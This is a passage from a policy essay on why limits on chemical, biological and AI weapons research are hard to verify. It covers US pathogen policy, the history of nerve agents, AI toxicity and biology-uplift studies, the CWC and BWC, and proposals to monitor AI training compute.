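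The tuberculosis projects suggest that the critics have a point. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd disease to dominate a list of pandemic risks. The policy does direct reviewers to consider how research contributes to medical treatments, and it does not ban work on countermeasures to biological weapons. How strict it is will depend on the agencies' guidance, for which the text sets a deadline of 120 days in one place and 180 days in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from late July, said the paused projects would stay paused until the agency had set its own requirements.

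The American rules depend mainly on what an experiment might produce, while the BWC depends on intended use. In principle, a foreign government can judge an experiment's possible results more easily than its purpose. The rules apply to the Pentagon's research as well as NIH's.

A suspicious rival would also notice that officials can ask for a faster review, within 30 days, if the work is "critical to national security" and its potential benefits exceed the risks. The board's annual public report will also leave out anything that might compromise national security. Both provisions are sensible for a government that takes biodefence seriously, but they mean outsiders will learn less about the projects that most worry them than about other research.

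### Insecticides and nerve agents

Some of the worst chemical weapons came from insecticide research. In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German firm IG Farben, was looking for new insecticides when he found tabun, the first nerve agent, which was far too poisonous to sell. German firms had to report discoveries with possible military uses, so the army soon learned of it. Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun during the Second World War, and Schrader's later work led to sarin.

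In the early 1950s, chemists at the British company ICI developed an insecticide that proved too dangerous for farmers to use. The British government's laboratory at Porton Down studied related compounds and shared the results with the United States, which later mass-produced one of the compounds as VX.

Neither firm was looking for a weapon when it made its discovery, and neither was responding to a rival state's weapon. The rivalry and domestic views therefore explain little about where nerve agents came from. They better explain what happened next, because both governments already had chemical weapons establishments that knew how to turn an unusually poisonous insecticide into a weapon.

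The overlap with civilian chemistry also misled Germany about its enemies. When Hitler asked about using nerve agents in 1943, Otto Ambros, an IG Farben director, reportedly warned him that the Allies could probably make them too, since much of the underlying chemistry was public. But the Allies knew nothing about the nerve agent tabun until they captured German shells in 1945. Germany's mistake may have discouraged it from using nerve agents, although confusion about what a rival has usually encourages states to build weapons.

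### The 40,000 molecules

In 2021 a small American drug-discovery company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, prepared a talk for a Swiss government conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons. Its software proposed new medicines and normally avoided toxic ones. As an experiment, the company's researchers had it look for toxic molecules instead. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues published the result in 2022 as *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*. In less than six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic. They included VX, other known agents, and many new compounds that the model predicted would be more toxic.

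The AI produced a list of 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be toxic, though press reports often made it sound as though it had invented 40,000 chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many are as toxic as predicted. Even a toxic molecule may be impossible to manufacture or too unstable to store.

A shortage of poisons has not been the main obstacle to making chemical weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, used sarin, a nerve agent discovered more than fifty years earlier. A new molecule would also not let a state evade the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon.

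The study is much better evidence about whether weapons work can be told apart from civilian research. The company used the same people, computers and software for medicines and for poisons, and changed only what it asked the software to produce. An inspector who visited a week earlier would have correctly concluded that it was a drug company.

### AI and biological risk

Most recent tests of AI and biology are about whether a chatbot could help a beginner. They point in different directions.

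The models do very well on written questions. In April 2025 the non-profit SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical problems in virology. OpenAI's o3 model got about 44% of the answers right, while expert virologists got 22% right on questions in their own specialities. The following month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone trying to make a biological weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July.

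In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation, had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt a series of ordinary biology tasks in a laboratory. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models. In the results, published in February 2026, about 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, which is no real difference, though the AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks.

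In mid-2025, people who knew the answer were still far from able to do the work. But AI has improved a great deal since then, so a trial of models from the summer of 2025 is weak evidence about the risk from current ones. The companies' safeguards don't prove that the models are dangerous either, since the companies added them because they were unsure.

None of these tests was designed to measure how much AI helps states, which already employ virologists. A government programme would probably gain more from specialised tools that design proteins or genomes, and from faster research in general. In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported the first working viruses with genomes designed by AI. These viruses infect only bacteria, and the scientists hope they will help treat infections that antibiotics can't. Earlier that year, Epoch AI found that only 3% of 375 biological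 AI models had any safeguards.

The American policy on pathogen research does not ban purely computational work, even if it includes designing new biological agents, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. Otherwise, the rules begin to apply when someone proposes to make such an agent. The White House science office will also set up a group to monitor AI in biology, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports.

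It makes sense to draw the line there because a file on a computer can't infect anybody, and a wider ban would catch a huge amount of ordinary medical research. The drawback is that more of the work now happens where rivals can't see it, whereas they can at least watch a laboratory's buildings, deliveries and staff. A state that did most of its early weapons research in software would give outsiders very little to notice until it began testing and production, and by then it might be close to having a weapon.

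## Whether limits on weapons research can be checked

Rival states that can't tell what each other's laboratories are doing could agree to let inspectors in. If neither was building the weapon the other feared, both would save the cost of preparing for it. States rarely make such agreements. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that they refuse because inspectors who see enough to reassure a rival also see things that would help the rival in a war. The usual explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state that isn't cheating can prove it by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

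### Reassurance and secrets

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state is tempted to arm and the other may inspect it. Whether the first state cheats in a given period depends on five quantities:

- λ, the chance that a secret attempt produces the weapon
- τ, the chance that the inspecting state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded
- *k*, the cost of the attempt
- *G*, how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if its rival caught and punished it
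- *S*, what the two states save by having a deal, which the rival can offer as a reward for compliance

If one ignores the discount on future payoffs, the state keeps its promise when:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward a state can expect to lose by cheating, since its rival withdraws the reward once it detects the attempt or sees the finished weapon. The right side is the state's expected gain.

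Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt costs 2 and has a 10% chance of success, the weapon is worth 100 and the deal saves 20. Inspectors then need at least a 33% chance of detecting an attempt. If better technology doubles the chance of success and nothing else changes, they need about an 88% chance.

A state will also accept only so much inspection. The more the inspecting state learns, the more it would gain by attacking or building up its own forces, and at some point it would prefer that to keeping the deal. Knowing this, the other state won't allow that much inspection. If the limit in the example is 60%, the two states can agree in the first case but not in the second. Without any limit, they could always agree on enough inspection, however tempting the weapon was. Coe and Vaynman therefore blame failed agreements on the secrets inspection would reveal rather than on the temptation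 of the weapon.

Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Because Iraq had hidden so much before, only very intrusive inspections would have convinced the United States that the programmes had stopped. Inspectors would have had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had concealed the weapons work. But the same office protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. Saddam kept obstructing the inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

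Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this problem the 2003 war would not have happened. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because some American officials wanted Saddam gone for other reasons. But the case shows how a state with no weapons can behave just like one that has them.

A state may also want to hide its weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, since nobody could build a battleship in secret. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors, and Britain objected. Its stocks were so low that the minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned how low they were, it would have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

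Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that check compliance without exposing military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The treaty it signed with the Soviet Union in 1987 allowed narrower inspections. One problem was that the banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the solution, a detector that told the missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off and revealed little else to inspectors.

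The arms races in these cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is not rare. It is probably worse for research than for finished weapons, which most of these talks were about. Coe and Vaynman point out that making the material for a nuclear bomb takes a few large, slow plants, while turning it into a weapon takes small experiments that could happen at many military bases. They expect a ban on the weapons work to need far more intrusive checks than a ban on making the material.

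### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has the most thorough inspection system of any treaty on the four technologies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs it with about 500 staff.

Members begin by declaring any chemical weapons they have, any plants that made them, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The convention sorts these chemicals into three lists, or schedules:

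- Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin. A member may keep up to one tonne in total for research, medicine or protection.
- Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial uses, usually on a small scale.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk. Phosgene, for example, was a weapon in the First World War and is now an ingredient of plastics.

Inspectors then visit about 240 of the declared plants each year to check that they are doing what their owners say. They also visit some plants that make other organic chemicals and could switch to making weapons.

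If an OPCW member suspects an undeclared site, it can ask for a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. The executive council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. The inspected state can still protect its secrets by covering equipment or shutting down computers, and it can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country.

In more than 25 years, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has used its power to demand an inspection of a suspected site in another member state. A government that asks for an inspection may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and if the inspectors find nothing, the suspect looks innocent. The United States also limited inspections on its own territory when it joined. Its law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take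 samples out of the country. Other states could reasonably ask for the same exceptions.

The chemical industry helped to make the Chemical Weapons Convention possible. American manufacturers advised the negotiators and tried out inspections at their own plants. They wanted to distance their business from poison gas and to protect their exports, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. The main US trade association warned the Senate that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. In the 1920s, by contrast, American chemists and veterans had helped to keep the Senate from voting on the Geneva Protocol.

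The Chemical Weapons Convention's greatest success is the destruction of declared weapons. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors confirmed in July 2023 that all of it had been destroyed. Declared stockpiles are well suited to inspection because inspectors can weigh them and watch their destruction.

### Syria and Russia

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after that year's large sarin attack. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international mission removed the following year. But Syria hadn't declared everything. In April 2017 its air force used sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, according to a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW. Russia, Syria's ally, then used its veto in the Security Council to end that investigation.

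The members responded in 2018 by giving the OPCW the power to name attackers itself. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including one with chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma. Chlorine has so many ordinary uses that it is on none of the schedules, so routine inspections would not have caught this. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. After the government fell in December 2024, its successor let inspectors in, and the OPCW estimated that they might need to visit more than 100 sites, about four times as many as Syria had originally declared.

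Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons by 2017. In 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England with a Novichok nerve agent, which Russia had never declared. Doctors found a similar poison in the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the identity of the chemicals in both cases, and Russia denied responsibility.

The US State Department has said every year since then that Russia is breaking the convention. Its 2022 findings also named Iran, Myanmar and Syria, according to Hernández and Quinn (2022), in *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. In 2024 the department accused Russian troops of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, in Ukraine. OPCW experts have found tear gas, which is also illegal as a weapon of war, in samples from the Ukrainian front, but they had no mandate to say who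 used it. The most recent accusation concerns Navalny's death in prison, which European governments blamed on epibatidine, a toxin from poison dart frogs. They reported its use at the Munich Security Conference, according to Giordano (2026), in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*.

Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in a 2023 election, but nobody has forced it to open a laboratory to inspectors. An assassination needs only a tiny amount of poison, and the CWC allows members to keep up to a tonne for protective research. Inspectors could confirm that Russia had given up an arsenal large enough for a major war, but they had no practical way to find out whether a small research programme had survived.

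### Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The convention's staff is a small support unit in Geneva, and nobody checks its members' annual declarations. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto.

The British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included inspections and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both, as Leitenberg recounts. American officials thought Moscow would never accept inspectors, and the chief US negotiator, James Leonard, later called the result a "gentleman's agreement", according to Cross and Klotz in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*. Washington had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by signing,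 while the Soviet Union was free to expand its secret programme.

After the CWC showed that states could agree on inspections, diplomats spent several years drafting a protocol to add them to the BWC. Members would have been able to request an investigation of a suspected violation, and officials would have visited sites chosen at random. The negotiators gradually replaced the word "verification", which critics thought promised too much, with "transparency". Cross and Klotz consider transparency the real purpose, because armies that can see more of each other's biodefence have less reason to start weapons programmes out of fear.

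The Bush administration rejected the protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator argued that the draft would not catch cheats and would put trade secrets and national security at risk. Six weeks later *The New York Times* revealed the three secret American biodefence projects, at least one of which would have been very hard to explain to foreign inspectors. Cross and Klotz put much of the blame on John Bolton, the official in charge of arms control, but the Obama administration didn't revive the protocol either. Coe and Vaynman's argument fits the American position well, because the United States was worried about what inspectors would learn from its legal work, or from work it considered legal.

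Cross and Klotz still think the BWC was worth having. They cite Seth Carus's count of 15 countries with known biological weapons programmes between 1915 and 2015, most of them small and short-lived. The weapons' low military value probably explains much of this. South Africa joined the BWC in 1975, after its scientists had judged the weapons useless in the local climate. It started a programme anyway in 1981, mainly to assassinate opponents of apartheid. Inspections might have exposed the programme, but they would not have removed the motive, which was unrelated to any foreign rival's research.

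### The visits that Russia agreed to

In September 1992 the United States and Britain got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, which briefly gave inspectors a way into the Soviet biological complex. It provided for visits to civilian sites and then to military ones, and for Russian visits to American and British sites in return.

American and British teams visited several nominally civilian laboratories, and Russian teams visited sites including plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer. The three governments then had to agree on rules for visiting the military sites. Leitenberg says that Russian negotiators obstructed these talks between 1993 and 1996 until they failed, while President Yeltsin ignored repeated appeals from President Clinton. As a result, the main military laboratories stayed closed to the visiting teams.

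American and European aid programmes were more effective than the agreement. They paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, and the donors got to see the laboratories they funded. This gave them reasonable assurance about sites run by Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry. The defence ministry didn't give donors the same access, either because it needed the money less or because it had more to hide.

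Since then, outsiders have had to rely largely on intelligence, whose quality is hard to judge. In 2020 the U.S. State Department had concerns about China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, but it concluded only about North Korea that the country had an offensive programme. A year later it said that Russia also "maintains an offensive" programme, in a passage that the U.S. Congress has quoted in a bill. The U.S. State Department (2025) reported on the same four countries in April 2025 and, according to The Washington Times (2025), said that the Chinese military was continuing biological and toxin research with possible military uses and was using AI in the work.

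The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized the 2020 edition of the department's report for offering little evidence. Publishing more could expose sources, so the accusing government has secrets to protect, as the accused government does. Without more evidence, a government that distrusts Washington cannot tell a sound finding from an exaggerated one.

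### An AI system that everyone can trust

In 2022 the BWC's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. It planned 60 days of meetings, ten of them on compliance and verification, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*. The chair's draft of the final report for the December 2025 session, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), proposed another working group to develop ways to check compliance. Members could not agree even on this proposal at the session. At the annual meeting of members that followed, Russia blocked the agenda, and the meeting ended after a day.

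President Trump had surprised the diplomats that September by telling the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had opposed verification for more than 20 years. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that Washington then published no plan and submitted no paper to the working group. At a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help countries to fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He discussed verification only in his last paragraph, which did not mention AI.

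Software could compare thousands of declarations, publications and purchases and flag oddities that a small staff would miss. But it would need honest data, and inspectors would still have to visit laboratories. Each government would also want to know who had built it. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from an institute at the US National Defense University, warns that people could modify the same algorithms to defeat the monitoring.

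The working group met again in August 2026 and made some progress on a body to review new science. Members still disagreed about controls on exports of biological materials, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They agreed only on a brief procedural report, and the support unit sent out a seventh revision of the draft a few days later (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)). That left five days of negotiation. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that when the group met on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded it that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance.

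### Monitoring AI computing

Since an AI model's purpose is so hard to see from outside, many proposals focus on the computers that train it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, examines a possible agreement between the United States and China that would not limit AI but would give each side warning of what the other was doing:

1. Each country declares in advance any training run that will use more than a set amount of computation.
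2. AI laboratories and data centre operators keep records that they can't alter without leaving traces.
3. A joint technical body compares the records with lists of each country's chips.
4. If the figures don't match, its staff can ask for limited access to the site.

Large data centres are easier to monitor than vaccine laboratories, and in this respect are more like missile silos. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity, and cooling and networking equipment, all housed in buildings that satellites can see. The chips come from a few suppliers. Special hardware might also confirm how much computation a chip had done without revealing what the computation was for.

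The same data centre may serve advertisers, researchers and intelligence agencies. To check that an AI training run stayed under a computing threshold, a monitor might need to know how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. The monitor could then work out how quickly the country could expand its computing in a crisis, where the bottlenecks are and how a company trains its best models. Even from a series of totals, it could infer how often a laboratory runs experiments. A government would also have to consider what better AI might extract from the stored records ten years later.

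Daley wants a system that can separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, as the neutron detector did for missiles. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in a few narrow tests, but nobody has shown that their methods would work against a hostile intelligence service.

The threshold becomes less meaningful as algorithms improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a training run just under the original limit can produce abilities that would once have needed eight times as much computation. Negotiators can lower the limit, but it would then cover many more data centres, including smaller ones that are easier to hide and have more civilian users. Inspections would have to become more intrusive to provide the same assurance. Developers can also improve a model's performance without a new training run by letting it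 compute for longer when someone uses it.

Governments would also have to decide how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number was based on seismology. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

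Daley's bargain also assumes that each country would rather be warned of the other's progress than hide its own. A country that expects a lasting advantage from its lead has little reason to announce its progress. The United States is well ahead in computing power, so by this logic China has more to gain from the agreement, although American officials are usually the ones who say they can't trust the other side.

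### Talks on military AI

Diplomats have mostly avoided these problems by discussing how armies should use AI rather than how to check that they comply. The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons, and their expert group had a mandate to finish before that treaty's review conference in November 2026. Its drafts would require human judgement and control over the use of force but leave each state to review its own weapons, with no foreign inspectors. Even full agreement on the text would therefore not let states check what was in a rival's software. The group also decides by consensus, which gives every military power a veto.

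A separate series of summits produces voluntary principles. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on responsible military AI, according to Reuters. The declaration isn't binding, and the United States and China, whose rivalry drives most of the spending, did not sign it.

The United States and China have discussed military uses of AI, but their written statements contain less than the headlines suggested. In November 2024 both governments published accounts of a meeting in which President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. At a second meeting, in Shenzhen that November, President Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need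 for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. In its account, China said that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that none of the written statements included this.

An incident channel could still be useful because it might keep one country from mistaking a malfunction for an attack. Fujimoto and Benz recommend such measures while real limits are unachievable. But none of these statements restricts what either country may develop, and neither country can check whether the other is keeping its promises.

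### Research and deployment

Successful checks have mostly covered weapons that armies had already built. Under New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries counted deployed missiles and warheads. Russia showed its Avangard glider to American inspectors in 2019 before putting it into service. The treaty did not stop either country from designing new gliders.

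A wider limit on gliders would probably have to cover the missile defences that prompted Russia to build them. The United States and Russia acknowledged this link between offensive and defensive weapons in New START's preamble (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). An agreement is now harder to reach because Washington would have to limit Golden Dome, a missile shield it is spending heavily to build. Since New START expired in February 2026, restraint has depended on statements by the two governments. An American official said later that month that he knew of no agreement behind them (Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*).

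Limits on deployment can increase spending on research. To win the Joint Chiefs' support for the 1963 test ban, President Kennedy promised to keep the weapons laboratories strong and to test actively underground. A government that has agreed not to deploy a weapon still worries that its rival will break the agreement, so it continues research to be prepared. The BWC and the CWC leave room for this by allowing protective work.

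Checking does remove some of the pressure, though, because good inspections can provide the confidence that, in Koubi's model, lets both states leave a weapon alone. Research also loses funding when no army expects to use the result. The Pentagon planned to halve its biological research budget after 1969, even though nobody was checking the Soviet Union. The other half continued as defensive research. On this record, checking can remove most of the pressure to deploy a weapon but only some of the pressure to fund research on it, and it does little about demand from a country's own laboratories and firms.

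AI may reverse this pattern. States can easily hide research on missiles and nerve gas but struggle to hide the arsenals. Developing the largest AI models is a huge industrial project, while deploying one may only require copying a file to a military computer. Governments that want to check limits on AI weapons will probably have to do so during training, while it still requires buildings that satellites can find.
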